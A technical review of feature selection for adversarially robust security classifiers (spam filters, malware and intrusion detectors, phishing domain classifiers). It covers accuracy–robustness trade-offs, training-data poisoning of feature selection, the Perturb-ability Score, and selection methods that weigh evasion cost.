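Redundant features help against an attacker who can change only a few features, because the classifier can spread its weight over them. Weak extra features help an attacker who can change every feature slightly, because each one adds a little to the total effect. Demontis and colleagues tested the first kind of attack on spam and PDF malware, and found that the support vector machine that restricted its largest weight held up best. A later section covers this way of evening out weights. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports that linear classifiers with few non-zero weights hold up better against L∞ attacks, which are the second kind.

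Small shifts to every feature suit attacks on images, where a faint change to all the pixels is invisible, but they don't describe a spammer well, who rewrites only a few words. Intrusion detection studies often model attacks this way anyway. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks that used between 12 and 123 traffic features. They measured resilience by the share of altered inputs that turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and this share rose steeply as the number of features increased beyond 30.

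Several configurations, however, became harder to fool when the number of features rose from 12, the smallest set, to 30. Their F1-score on clean data, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, also rose from 0.96–0.98 to at least 0.995. elShehaby and Matrawy assumed a white-box attacker with direct control of the features, an assumption they describe as deliberately generous.

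In *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026) compared four standard reduction methods across five classifiers and found no uniform effect. One of their attacks added the same amount to every feature of every test input. All four methods made a support vector machine lose less accuracy to this attack, but recursive feature elimination, a form of backward elimination, made a decision tree lose more. Their measure compares only the size of the loss, which can shrink even when the classifier is no better under attack. If a method cuts clean accuracy from 95% to 85% and leaves accuracy under attack at 60%, for example, the loss shrinks from 35 points to 25.

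Which features a classifier uses also matters more than how many it uses. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) tested a detector that labels each file according to the most similar training files. Every malware sample in the test evaded the detector when it used EMBER, a large public set of malware features. When it used a smaller set that the researchers had picked by hand, 93.5% of samples failed to evade it, but the smaller set gave the detector less information. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) found that successful evasions relied on a few influential features that were easy to change. Even a set that emphasised a website's infrastructure, which is harder to fake, included the state of the site's security certificate. Where an attacker could still improve that feature easily, the median evasion cost was 1 to 2 units.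 Redundant features therefore protect a classifier only if an attacker cannot evade it by changing a few easy ones.

### A limit on any classifier

Researchers also find this conflict when they compare kinds of classifier instead of feature sets. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) found that intrusion detectors with higher clean accuracy tended to be less resilient. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that no classifier can avoid this trade-off for some kinds of data.

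In the paper's model, each input belongs to one of two equally common categories, y = +1 or y = −1. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. Each weak feature has the correct sign only about 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has the correct sign about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features. An attacker who can shift each feature by 2η = 0.06 can move their mean from 0.03 to −0.03, so their average has the wrong sign about 99.9% of the time. The same shift hardly affects the first feature, which is always +1 or −1.

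The theorem concerns robust accuracy, the share of inputs a classifier still gets right after the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the attacker can shift each feature by at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ δp / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 19%. The limit exists because an attack produces inputs that look just like some clean inputs from the other category. The table shows how often the first feature points to the same category as the weak features taken together.

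| | They agree | They disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 95% (both right) | 5% (weak features right) |
| Attacked inputs | 5% (both wrong) | 95% (first feature right) |

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes mistakes on only 1% of clean inputs, so it can follow the first feature in at most a fifth of the clean cases where the two features disagree. Attacked cases where they disagree have the same feature values, so it also follows the first feature in at most a fifth of those. This limits its accuracy under attack to a fifth of 95%, or 19%. Making its mistakes where the features agree would help even less. If clean accuracy drops to 96%, the limit rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

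More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the data's distribution. Tsipras and colleagues allow changes to inputs from both categories, whereas in security attackers change only malicious inputs. The same reasoning applies with the false positive rate in place of δ. At a 1% false positive rate, no detector in this model could catch more than 19% of the altered malicious inputs.

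Tsipras and colleagues also tested the idea on real images by training a linear classifier to tell handwritten fives from sevens. They began with the pixels most strongly correlated with the correct answer and added progressively weaker ones. Beyond a certain point, adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered resilience. With only a few strong pixels, ordinary training gave better resilience than adversarial training, which trains a classifier on the most damaging altered examples it can find. The attacker in this test could shift every pixel slightly, so the result does not contradict Li and Vorobeychik's advice to keep more word features.

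### Whether the conflict is inherent

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, accept the theorem but dispute that real images resemble the data it assumes. They call data r-separated if any two inputs from different categories are at least 2r apart. For such data, they prove that some classifier is perfectly accurate both on clean inputs and on inputs changed by up to r. It assigns each input to the nearest category. An input moved by at most r is still within r of its own category and at least r from any other.

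Tsipras and colleagues' data is not separated in this way, because the first feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features of the two categories overlap. Yang and colleagues measured the gaps between categories in four image datasets, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, every test image differed by at least 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, from every training image of another category. Standard attacks on this dataset shift each pixel by at most 0.031. Apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images, the gap was at least three times the attack limit in all four datasets.

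They conclude that the conflict comes from current training methods. Those methods still gave up a lot of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network correctly classified 93.8% of clean images and none of the attacked ones. The method that did best under attack scored 84.5% on clean images and 48.6% on attacked ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised these figures to 84.7% and 52.3%.

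Training may fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. A learning algorithm can reach 100% clean accuracy on all of them, but no algorithm that learns from examples can average even 51% robust accuracy.

For security features, the useful part of Yang and colleagues' argument is the idea of a gap between malicious and harmless inputs. Because only malicious inputs change, a detector can in principle be both resilient and accurate if no malicious input can be made indistinguishable from a harmless one within the attack budget. Their measurements do not show that such a gap exists for spam or malware. Image attacks have to stay too small to notice, whereas a spammer can add 150 words to an email. Yang and colleagues also warn that curated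 datasets may give a false sense of security and that small shifts cover only a fraction of possible attacks.

The gap also helps reconcile the findings on feature counts. If the cost of an attack is the sum of its costs for each feature, then removing a feature can never widen the gap, because no feature adds a negative amount to the total. Extra features therefore do no harm in themselves, and a classifier could ignore the weak ones. They become a weakness when training gives them influence that an attacker can exploit at low cost. A later section describes selection methods that try to avoid this by taking evasion cost into account.

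### Corrupting the selection itself

An attacker who poisons the training data may be able to influence which features the designer chooses. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, using a PDF malware detector with 114 keyword features and 300 training files. They added malicious training examples designed to cause as many errors as possible, and compared LASSO with ridge regression and the elastic net. Ridge regression penalises squared weights, which spreads weight over more features, and the elastic net combines the LASSO and ridge penalties.

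When poisoned examples made up 20% of the training data, LASSO's classification error rose from 2% to 20%. The other two methods did slightly better. LASSO's choice of features became unstable with much less poisoning. Xiao and colleagues compared the top 30 features before and after poisoning, using an index that is 1 for identical sets and 0 for the overlap expected by chance, about 8 of the 30 features. With less than 5% of the data poisoned, or about 15 files, LASSO's index was already close to 0. Ridge regression was more stable, probably because individual training examples had less influence on its weights.

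The attack worked about as well when the attacker had only similar data instead of the real training set. Xiao and colleagues also describe a more targeted version, which they did not test. The attacker would poison the data so that the designer selects features that are easy to change, then change those features to evade the finished classifier.

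## Dropping features the attacker can change

The most direct response to a feature that attackers can change cheaply is to stop using it. In its strictest form, this method has four steps:

1. List every feature the classifier could use.
2. Judge which of them an attacker could change without spoiling the attack.
3. Remove those features and retrain the classifier on the rest.
4. Measure how much clean accuracy this costs.

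If the judgement in step 2 is right, the attacker cannot alter the classifier's input, so evasion is impossible at any attack budget. Researchers have tested this strict method mostly on network intrusion detectors, because the rules of network communication make some features much harder to change than others. Later sections cover less strict methods, such as Katzir and Elovici's exclusion algorithm, and methods that use recorded malware attacks to make the judgement.

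### Who controls the features of a connection

Many intrusion detectors use flow records and never inspect the content of network traffic. Each record summarises one connection between two computers. It typically lists the two addresses, the port numbers (which identify the program the traffic is for on each computer), the protocol, the duration, the number and size of the packets, and the time between them. Many of these measurements are recorded separately for forward traffic, from the client to the server, and backward traffic, from the server to the client.

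An attacker guessing passwords on someone else's server can wait longer between packets or pad them with meaningless bytes, which changes the gaps, sizes and duration. Changing the destination address would send the attack to the wrong machine. The server sets the size of its replies, so the attacker has only indirect influence over the backward features. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) adds an intermediate group of features, which are statistics that an attacker can shift by repeating the same behaviour over many connections.

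### The Perturb-ability Score

elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, turn this kind of judgement into a number. A score of 0 means that an attacker can hardly change the feature without breaking the connection or the attack, and a score of 1 means that nothing stands in the way. The designer first gives each feature five component scores:

| Component | Question | Score |
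|---|---|---|
| PS₁ | Does the feature identify the protocol, an address or a port, or describe how the connection functions, such as its service or state? | 0 if yes, 1 if no |
| PS₂ | How many values, V, can it take? | 0 if V = 1; 0.5 + 0.5 × (V − 2) / 253 if V is 2 to 255; 1 if V is larger |
| PS₃ | With how many other features, n, does it correlate strongly? | 0.5 + 0.5 / 2ⁿ |
| PS₄ | Can the attacker reach it? | 1 for forward features; for backward features and those that span several connections, 1 if they closely follow one forward feature, 0.5 if they depend on several, 0 if on none |
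| PS₅ | Would changing it mean altering the whole flow, as with an average? | 0.5 if yes, 1 if no |

PS₂ is lower for features with few possible values because the attacker has fewer changes to choose from. The limit of 255 comes from image recognition, where a pixel has about that many brightness levels. PS₃ accounts for conflicting changes. An attack algorithm may generate a longer duration and shorter gaps between packets, which no real connection can combine. elShehaby and Matrawy put the chance that two correlated features need compatible changes at 50%, and halve it for each further feature. They keep PS₃ at 0.5 or above because some attackers change features blindly, without following an algorithm, and a very well-informed attacker might avoid the conflict.

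The total score is the geometric mean of the five components:

PS = (PS₁ × PS₂ × PS₃ × PS₄ × PS₅)^(1/5)

The table shows three features scored by hand. The scores assume that each of the two gap features correlates strongly with three others and that the destination port correlates with none. The real number of correlated features depends on the dataset.

| | Longest gap between forward packets | Average gap between forward packets | Destination port |
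|---|---|---|---|
| PS₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PS₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PS₃ | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 1 |
| PS₄ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PS₅ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0 |

An attacker can lengthen the longest gap by delaying a single packet, but has to adjust many packets to control the average gap. The destination port gets 0 because an attacker who changes it no longer reaches the targeted program, which makes one factor in the product 0. An ordinary average would give the port 0.80, almost the same as the 0.81 for the average gap. Multiplying the components accounts for the fact that one insurmountable obstacle stops the attacker, however easy everything else is.

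elShehaby and Matrawy call a feature low if its total is 0, high if it is at least 0.87, and medium if it lies in between. The cut-off of 0.87 is the fifth root of 0.5, so a feature with one component at 0.5 and the rest at 1 still counts as high. In UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of recorded and labelled traffic, 25 of the 47 features are low, 4 are medium and 18 are high. In a corrected version of another dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 38 of 88 are low, 19 are medium and 31 are high.

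### Detection before and after selection

elShehaby and Matrawy trained four kinds of classifier on all the features and then on the low ones alone. They also used a third dataset, MCFP, which contains the actual packets sent by malware and by ordinary programs. The table gives F1-scores on clean data before and after selection.

| Classifier | UNSW-NB15 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | MCFP |
|---|---|---|---|
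| Neural network | 0.9557 → 0.9544 | 0.9997 → 0.9998 | 0.9995 → 0.9990 |
| Support vector machine | 0.9543 → 0.9543 | 0.9991 → 0.9989 | 0.9852 → 0.9891 |
| Random forest | 0.9607 → 0.9585 | 0.9999 → 0.9998 | 1.0000 → 1.0000 |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.9573 → 0.9543 | 0.9997 → 0.9996 | 0.9990 → 1.0000 |

The largest loss is 0.003, even though selection removed about half of the features or more in the first two datasets.

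The researchers tested resilience with an existing attack that adds a few random bytes to real packets without any knowledge of the detector. An attempt succeeded if it turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Before selection, the attack succeeded against the support vector machine in 22.5% of attempts with TCP packets and 39.4% with UDP packets (the two main protocols for carrying data), and against the convolutional network in 38.4% of attempts with UDP. It never succeeded in the other five combinations of classifier and protocol. After selection, the success rate was 0% for all eight combinations.

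A rate of 0% is expected once no remaining feature depends on packet size, because padding then can't change the classifier's input or its output. The test confirms that the score identified the features this attack affects, but it can't show that an attacker has no way to change the features that remain.

elShehaby and Matrawy also mapped the techniques in eight earlier papers on altering real traffic to the features they would affect. Most of these features had high scores, and the same few kept recurring: forward packet length, forward payload size and the gaps between forward packets. This is better evidence that the score matches what attackers do, although the mapping relied on the researchers' own reading of the papers.

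### Masking instead of removing

Removing a feature changes the number of inputs the classifier expects, so the designer has to retrain it. Masking keeps the input but always fills it with the same neutral value, such as the feature's average in the training data. The attacker can still change the real feature, but the classifier never receives the new value.

If the designer masks a feature during training as well as in use, the classifier learns nothing from it, so masking has nearly the same effect as removing the feature. F1-scores on all three datasets were again almost the same as with all features. Masking only in use needs no retraining, and the designer can change the list of masked features at any time, but the classifier loses features it has learned to rely on. On MCFP, this cut the support vector machine's detection rate from 99.7% to 30.6%. The padding attack still had a success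 rate of 0%, but attackers have little need for padding when the detector misses 69% of unaltered malicious traffic. Corrections such as adjusting the decision threshold and the neutral values raised the F1-score for malicious traffic from 0.44 to 0.82.

Masking features while the classifier was in use worked much better in another test. Two algorithms that edit feature lists, within limits meant to keep the lists realistic, had fooled classifiers trained on UNSW-NB15 in 19.8% and 59.7% of attempts. Masking the high-scoring features reduced both rates to 0% and kept accuracy on unaltered data above 99%. Adversarial training reduced the rates to 0.8% and 3.9%, and generating the training examples took over 40 minutes for each attack.

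### Larger losses in botnet detection

Earlier tests of feature removal had much worse results. Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning*, studied detectors for botnets, groups of infected computers that a criminal controls through a server. They simulated an operator slightly increasing the duration of the bots' connections and the number of bytes and packets exchanged. Detection by a random forest, a neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier fell to about a third of its original rate.

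When Apruzzese and colleagues removed the features related to duration, bytes and packets, the attack had no effect. But performance on unaltered traffic fell "well below acceptable values" for an intrusion detector. They note that removing only the less influential of these features would reduce this loss but would not stop every evasion.

*Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports a similar test on six botnet families. Each random forest used 20 features. The simulated attacker increased up to four of them, adding 1 to 120 seconds, 1 to 1,024 bytes or 1 to 100 packets. The average detection rate fell from 96.8% to 25.7%. The table shows the results on clean traffic after the researchers removed the four features and retrained the forests.

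| Measure on clean traffic | All 20 features | Without the four |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 96.8% | 89.7% |
| Share of alarms that are real | 97.7% | 85.0% |
| F1-score | 0.973 | 0.873 |

By these averages, the smaller set produces roughly seven times as many false alarms per malicious flow. It also may not stop the attack. The four removed features were duration, outgoing bytes, incoming bytes and total packets. The remaining 16 included total bytes, bytes per second, bytes per packet and packets per second, all of which change when the attacker adds data or delays. Removing these related features too would probably have reduced accuracy further. The researchers did not report how the reduced detector performed under attack.

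Defences that kept all 20 features did not reduce detection without an attack, but they recovered only part of the detection lost under attack. Retraining on altered examples raised the detection rate under attack to 49.9%. Distillation, which trains a second forest on the first forest's probabilities instead of on yes-or-no labels, raised it to 51.5%.

The difference from elShehaby and Matrawy's results probably comes more from the data and the available features than from the method. When some features are dropped, a detector with dozens of overlapping features has more useful ones left than a detector with 20. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is also an easy dataset. In their later study of neural networks, elShehaby and Matrawy found that 12 of its 123 processed features accounted for about 95% of total importance, by a standard statistic that scores each feature separately. If many different subsets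 of features give nearly perfect results, removing some features will cause almost no loss, even if it would hurt performance on a harder problem.

### Letting an attack choose the features

A designer can attack the classifier and see which features the attack exploits, instead of judging each feature by hand. McCarthy, Andriotis and colleagues tried this in 2021 with a detector for distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic from many computers (*Feature Vulnerability and Robustness Assessment against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*). They used 50,000 records from the CICIDS2017 dataset, about half of them malicious.

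They attacked the classifier with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a white-box technique that shifts all features at once, each in the direction that increases the classifier's error. After each attack, they removed the feature that had changed most, retrained the classifier and attacked it again.

| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 100.00% | 58.57% (± 15.03) |
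| After removing the most-changed features | No loss | 78.63% (± 8.23) |

With two categories of nearly equal size, 58.57% is little better than guessing. The improvement is substantial, but results varied a lot between training runs, and it also depends on how far the attack can shift each feature. When the attack could move each feature by 5% of its range, reducing the classifier to about 50 features cancelled the attack's effect. At 10%, the classifier had to be reduced to about 20 features, and at 15% even that was not enough.

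In a separate experiment, McCarthy and colleagues ranked features by importance to find the best compromise between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. They chose the top 20, which gave a clean accuracy of about 85%. This set includes the total length of forward packets, the longest forward packet and the longest gap between packets, all of which an attacker can change by padding or delaying traffic. It also includes the protocol, which FGSM shifts like any other number. A feature set that does well against FGSM can therefore still be easy to manipulate in practice. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker must keep some features unchanged, such as the destination address and port, but they leave this restriction to future work.

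Duplicate records may also have inflated the perfect clean accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), which uses a corrected version of the same dataset, removed 384,746 exact duplicates. If copies of a record end up in both the training and test data, a classifier can score well by memorising them.

### Malicious domain names

In *Less is More*, Hajaj, Hason and colleagues applied feature removal to web domains used for phishing and malware. Their data contained 1,356 malicious and 5,345 harmless web addresses, and they started with nine features common in earlier research. They varied one feature of the malicious domains at a time over its possible values and recorded how many of the domains a neural network still detected. They also considered how hard each change would be to make in practice.

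| Feature | Kept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the name | No | An attacker can buy a shorter or longer name |
| Randomness of its characters | No | Names with suitable values, such as "ddcd.cc", are for sale |
| Longest run of one repeated character | Yes | Malicious names have short runs already |
| Number of internet addresses | No | An attacker can add more to the domain's records |
| Number of countries they are in | No | An attacker can use addresses in other countries |
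| Average storage time | Yes | Even drastic changes barely affected detection |
| Variation in storage time | No | A high enough value made malicious domains pass |
| Registration period | Yes | Suitable old domains are expensive and slow to find |
| Time between creation and last update | Yes | Suitable domains are even harder to find |

(Storage time is how long other computers may keep a domain's address before looking it up again.)

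Two of the four features kept are easy to change. An attacker can pick a name without repeated letters and set any storage time. Hajaj and colleagues kept storage time because changing it had little influence on this network, but a classifier retrained on only four features may rely on it more. Unlike how hard a feature is to change, its influence depends on the classifier, so a designer who keeps a feature because it has little influence has to check it again after retraining.

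They then added four features. Two are scores for the countries and networks that a site communicates with, based on how often each occurs among malicious sites. The other two are the number of recorded changes to the domain's address records and the time left on its security certificate. The table gives F1-scores on clean data.

| Classifier | Nine original features | Four kept | Four kept and four new |
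|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 53.2% | 49.4% | 65.6% |
| Support vector machine | 91.4% | 69.9% | 92.0% |
| Extreme learning machine (a fast-training neural network) | 92.9% | 95.8% | 97.1% |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 90.2% | 88.8% | 98.4% |

Removing five features helped one classifier, slightly hurt two and badly damaged the support vector machine, so the cost of removal depends on the classifier as well as the data. Replacing the lost information with features that are harder to fake more than made up for the loss in every case. (The models with new features trained and tested on a quarter of the data, because the researchers needed the rest to rate countries and networks.)

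Hajaj and colleagues plot detection under manipulation for one feature at a time, so their plots show little about how detection changes when an attacker manipulates several together. They consider certificates hard to fake because getting one involves an identity check that would expose the attacker. However, the phishing study in the previous section found that an attacker could often improve this feature easily.

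### Judgement calls behind the score

elShehaby and Matrawy assume that the attacker may know the type of classifier but not which features it uses, and cannot send it test inputs. They also describe their defence as independent of what the attacker knows. The two statements fit together only if the remaining features really are out of reach. If they are, knowing the list doesn't help. If a few are not, an attacker who knows the list can concentrate on them. An attacker who suspects that a defender uses the score can also work out much of the list from the published rules.

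Some attackers can change features that score 0. The rule for PS₁ covers all port numbers, but a client can normally choose its own source port. The rule for PS₄ treats most backward features as inaccessible, which makes sense when the attacker targets someone else's server. But a botnet operator controls the server as well as the infected computers, and can change the server's listening port and the size of its replies. The simulated attackers in the 2019 botnet tests increased the number of bytes the server sent back. A designer therefore has to rescore the features for each kind of attack.

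The finer numerical thresholds affect only designers who also keep medium features. elShehaby and Matrawy used their judgement to set the limits of 2 and 255 values, the floor of 0.5 and the way the components combine, and they advise engineers to adjust them. The strictest version keeps only features with a total of exactly 0, and only PS₁, PS₂ and PS₄ can be 0. PS₂ is 0 only for a feature that never varies, which is useless anyway. Under this version, the choice therefore depends on whether the feature is essential to the connection and whether the attacker can reach it.

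Keeping some changeable features is risky. Sheatsley and colleagues found that attacks on intrusion detectors succeeded 50% of the time by changing just five randomly selected features. elShehaby and Matrawy, who cite this finding, reply that those attacks edited feature lists instead of real traffic, and that their own defence would probably leave an attacker fewer than five features to change.

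A feature that is hard to fake can still be a poor guide to new traffic. Arp and colleagues warn that a classifier given network addresses may learn which address ranges the attackers in the training data used, instead of what attacks look like. Port numbers carry a similar risk. elShehaby and Matrawy reduced it by converting each destination address to a geographic region and each destination port to the application that uses it. They left addresses out of the MCFP tests. But a region can mislead a classifier in the same way if all the attacks in a dataset came from the same few machines. Test data from the same recordings would not reveal the problem, because it would contain the same accidental pattern.

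*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* suggests that current testing has a serious gap. Its detectors held up better against altered features than against types of attack missing from their training data. A good result in an evasion test is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will handle a new kind of attack.

### Whether these attacks work in real traffic

Much of the evidence on resilience comes from feature-space attacks, which here edit the flow record instead of the packets it summarises. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), Espindola, Santin and colleagues checked how often edited records were internally inconsistent. They attacked a neural network that had detected 4,788 denial-of-service records from UNSW-NB15. They used FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and keeps the total change within a limit.

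They then applied eight consistency rules. For example, the average packet length must lie between the shortest and the longest, the two fields that store the total number of bytes must match, and a flow without replies must have zeros in its backward fields. All the original records passed. The table shows the results when the attacks could shift each feature by up to a tenth of its range.

| Features changed | Attack | Records that evaded detection | Share of these that broke a rule |
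|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | FGSM | 2,942 | 2.0% |
| Timing | PGD | 2,872 | 56.3% |
| Volume | FGSM | 3,467 | 98.7% |
| Volume | PGD | 3,895 | All but one record |
| Both | FGSM | 2,910 | 98.5% |
| Both | PGD | 3,871 | 99.8% |

Almost none of the records that evaded the detector with altered volume features could have come from real packets. When Espindola and colleagues instead altered the timing and length of real packets and computed records from them, every record passed the check for whether real packets could produce it. They did not measure whether these records evaded the detector.

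Seven of the eight rules concern packet lengths and byte counts, so a timing attack could break only the rule about flows without replies. The low figure for timing under FGSM therefore does not show that those evasions were realistic. The figures for the two attacks differ only because of how often each attack put non-zero values in the fields that rule covers. Even a record that passes every rule may be impossible to produce. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* enforces eight mathematical relationships between features during its attacks, but still warns that a matching sequence of packets may not exist.

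Restricting an attack to features the attacker controls does not solve the problem either. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) calls this restriction necessary but not sufficient. Its own attacks can produce a fractional number of packets or an average size that does not match the total, and the paper does not check whether the altered traffic would still do harm.

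These findings weaken the case for removing features just because an attack on the flow record exploits them, as McCarthy and colleagues did. Such an attack may depend on combinations of feature values that no traffic could produce. But this does not make the features safe to keep, because the random padding that elShehaby and Matrawy tested changed real packets and got past two of their four classifiers without using any information about them.

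## Weighing accuracy against evasion cost when selecting features

Removing every feature an attacker can change works best when each feature is either clearly within the attacker's control or clearly outside it. Many features, such as the age of a phishing site's domain, fall in between. Dropping all of these may reduce accuracy too much, while keeping them all may make evasion too easy. A designer can instead look for the feature set that best balances accuracy on unmanipulated data against evasion cost.

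Katzir and Elovici (2018), in *Quantifying the resilience of machine learning classifiers used for cyber security*, proposed two feature-selection algorithms. The first selects only features that the adversary cannot realistically modify. The second lets the designer control how much accuracy to give up for resilience. Both use a model of the attacker's budget and the cost of manipulating each feature, so which changes count as realistic depends on the attacker. A change that is too expensive for a spammer may be affordable for a government agency.

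They also defined a metric called the model robustness (MRB) score, which compares the resilience of different classifiers. They tested their approach on dynamic malware classification, which judges a program by what it does when it runs, and concluded that selecting features with the adversary in mind can produce more resilient classifiers. (They also found ensembles more resilient than single models, which a later section discusses.)

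How much accuracy to give up for resilience is a matter of judgment. In the malware tests of *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, 98.5% of samples failed to evade a random forest that used the hand-picked features. Its AUC was 94.6%, which is the probability that it scored a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one. The researchers call this the best trade-off "in our opinion", and a designer with a different tolerance for errors could reasonably disagree.

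### One score for accuracy and evasion cost

Zhang and colleagues wrote the trade-off as a formula:

maximise G(θ) + λS(θ), where θ contains exactly m features

Here θ is a set of features, and G(θ) is how well a classifier using that set performs when nobody is attacking. Zhang and colleagues used clean accuracy for G. S(θ) is how hard the classifier is to evade, measured as the average minimum cost of getting a malicious input past it. The number λ is the weight of S relative to G.

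Accuracy can't exceed 1, but the evasion cost S may be a count of ten or more words. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide S by its largest value among the feature sets they are comparing. The table shows an invented example with three feature sets, where the largest S is 9 words.

| Set | Clean accuracy | Evasion cost | Cost / 9 | Score at λ = 0.01 | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
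| A | 0.98 | 2 | 0.222 | **0.982** | 1.002 | 1.091 |
| B | 0.97 | 6 | 0.667 | 0.977 | **1.037** | 1.303 |
| C | 0.90 | 9 | 1.000 | 0.910 | 1.000 | **1.400** |

Set B scores higher than A once λ exceeds 0.01 × 9/4, or about 0.023, because its four extra words of evasion cost then outweigh its 0.01 lower accuracy. Set C scores higher than B once λ exceeds 0.07 × 9/3 = 0.21. At λ = 0.1, one extra word of evasion cost is worth 0.1/9, or about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy.

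Few designers could specify such an exchange rate in advance. Zhang and colleagues instead decide how much performance on unattacked data they are willing to lose, then pick the largest λ that stays within this limit. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the designer in the example would choose B, because C is eight points less accurate than A.

The rescaling depends on which sets are being compared, so a value of λ that suits one comparison may not suit another. Without C, the largest evasion cost would be 6, and B would score higher than A above λ = 0.015 instead of 0.023.

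Adding the two terms can also exclude a good compromise. Suppose a fourth set, D, has an accuracy of 0.94 and an evasion cost of 7. A designer who can accept losing four points of accuracy would want D, which is harder to evade than A or B. But D scores higher than B only when λ is above 0.27, and C scores higher than D when λ is above 0.18, so D never has the highest score. If there are only a few candidate sets, it is safer to rule out those that are too inaccurate and then pick the remaining set with the highest evasion cost.

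### Building the set one feature at a time

With 500 features, there are far too many possible sets to test them all. Zhang and colleagues therefore adapted forward selection and backward elimination, the two standard wrapper methods. The forward version works as follows:

1. Start with no features.
2. For each unused feature, form a candidate set by adding it to the current set.
3. Train a classifier on each candidate set and measure its accuracy on examples held out from training.
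4. Simulate attacks on each classifier, using held-out malicious examples, and average the costs of the cheapest evasions found.
5. Divide λ by the largest of these averages.
6. Keep the candidate set with the highest value of G + λS.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the set has m features.

The backward version uses the same score to decide which feature to remove at each step. Without the simulated attacks and the S term, both versions are ordinary wrapper selection.

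Neither version reconsiders its earlier choices, so the final set may not be the best one of its size. *Robusta* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead searches for features using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the highest reward. This search also considers both clean accuracy and performance under attack.

The simulated attack depends on the classifier. If the classifier adds up the weights of words, the attacker changes the words with the largest effect first. If the boundary between the categories is curved, Zhang and colleagues use gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change that lowers the suspicion score fastest. Once the input gets past the classifier, the attack moves it back towards the original to reduce the evasion cost.

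This search can get stuck where no small change affects the score. Zhang and colleagues therefore run it twice, once from the malicious input and once from the most similar harmless example, and keep the result with the lower evasion cost. Both runs may still miss the lowest-cost evasion, which would make S too high and the classifier look safer than it is. The method also needs a score that changes smoothly with the features. A decision tree's output changes in jumps, so trees and random forests would require a different attack.

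### Tests on spam and PDF malware

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with ordinary wrapper selection on two tasks. One task used emails from TREC 2007, a public collection for testing spam filters.

| | Spam | PDF malware |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails | 5,591 harmless and 5,993 malicious files |
| Features available | 500 words | 114 keyword counts |
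| Support vector machine | Straight boundary | Curved boundary |
| Selection method | Forward | Backward |
| λ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Repetitions | 5 | 10 |
| Training / test examples per repetition | 2,500 / 2,500 | 500 / 500 |
| Largest attack | 20 changed words | 50 added keywords |

For spam, they tried λ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and chose 0.5. They allowed the detection rate on unaltered mail to fall by at most 1%, with the false positive rate fixed at 1%.

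The two methods detected about the same share of unaltered spam. Ordinary selection was sometimes slightly better, but the difference was never statistically significant. Once the attacker started changing words, the new method detected significantly more spam with 100, 200, 300 and 400 features. This held both for an attacker who knew everything about the filter and for one who had only a substitute filter trained on 500 emails.

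The method made evasion harder but did not prevent it. An attacker who had only the substitute, but knew which words the filter used, could still evade it almost every time by changing up to 20 words.

In the invented example, λ = 0.5 selected the least accurate set, but in the spam test the same value barely affected accuracy. This is probably because many sets of words identify spam almost equally well, so the method could choose among them by evasion cost. A detector with fewer good features to choose from might lose much more accuracy at the same λ.

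The PDF results were weaker. The new method usually detected more altered malware on average, again without a significant loss on unaltered files. But results varied much more between repetitions, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the smaller training sets and the curved boundary. Few of the differences were statistically significant against an attacker with full knowledge. Against an attacker with a substitute, the advantage was significant for sets of 23, 46 and 68 features once the attacker could add more than three keywords. The evidence for the method is therefore stronger when the attacker has to guess, which is the more common situation, than when the attacker has full knowledge.

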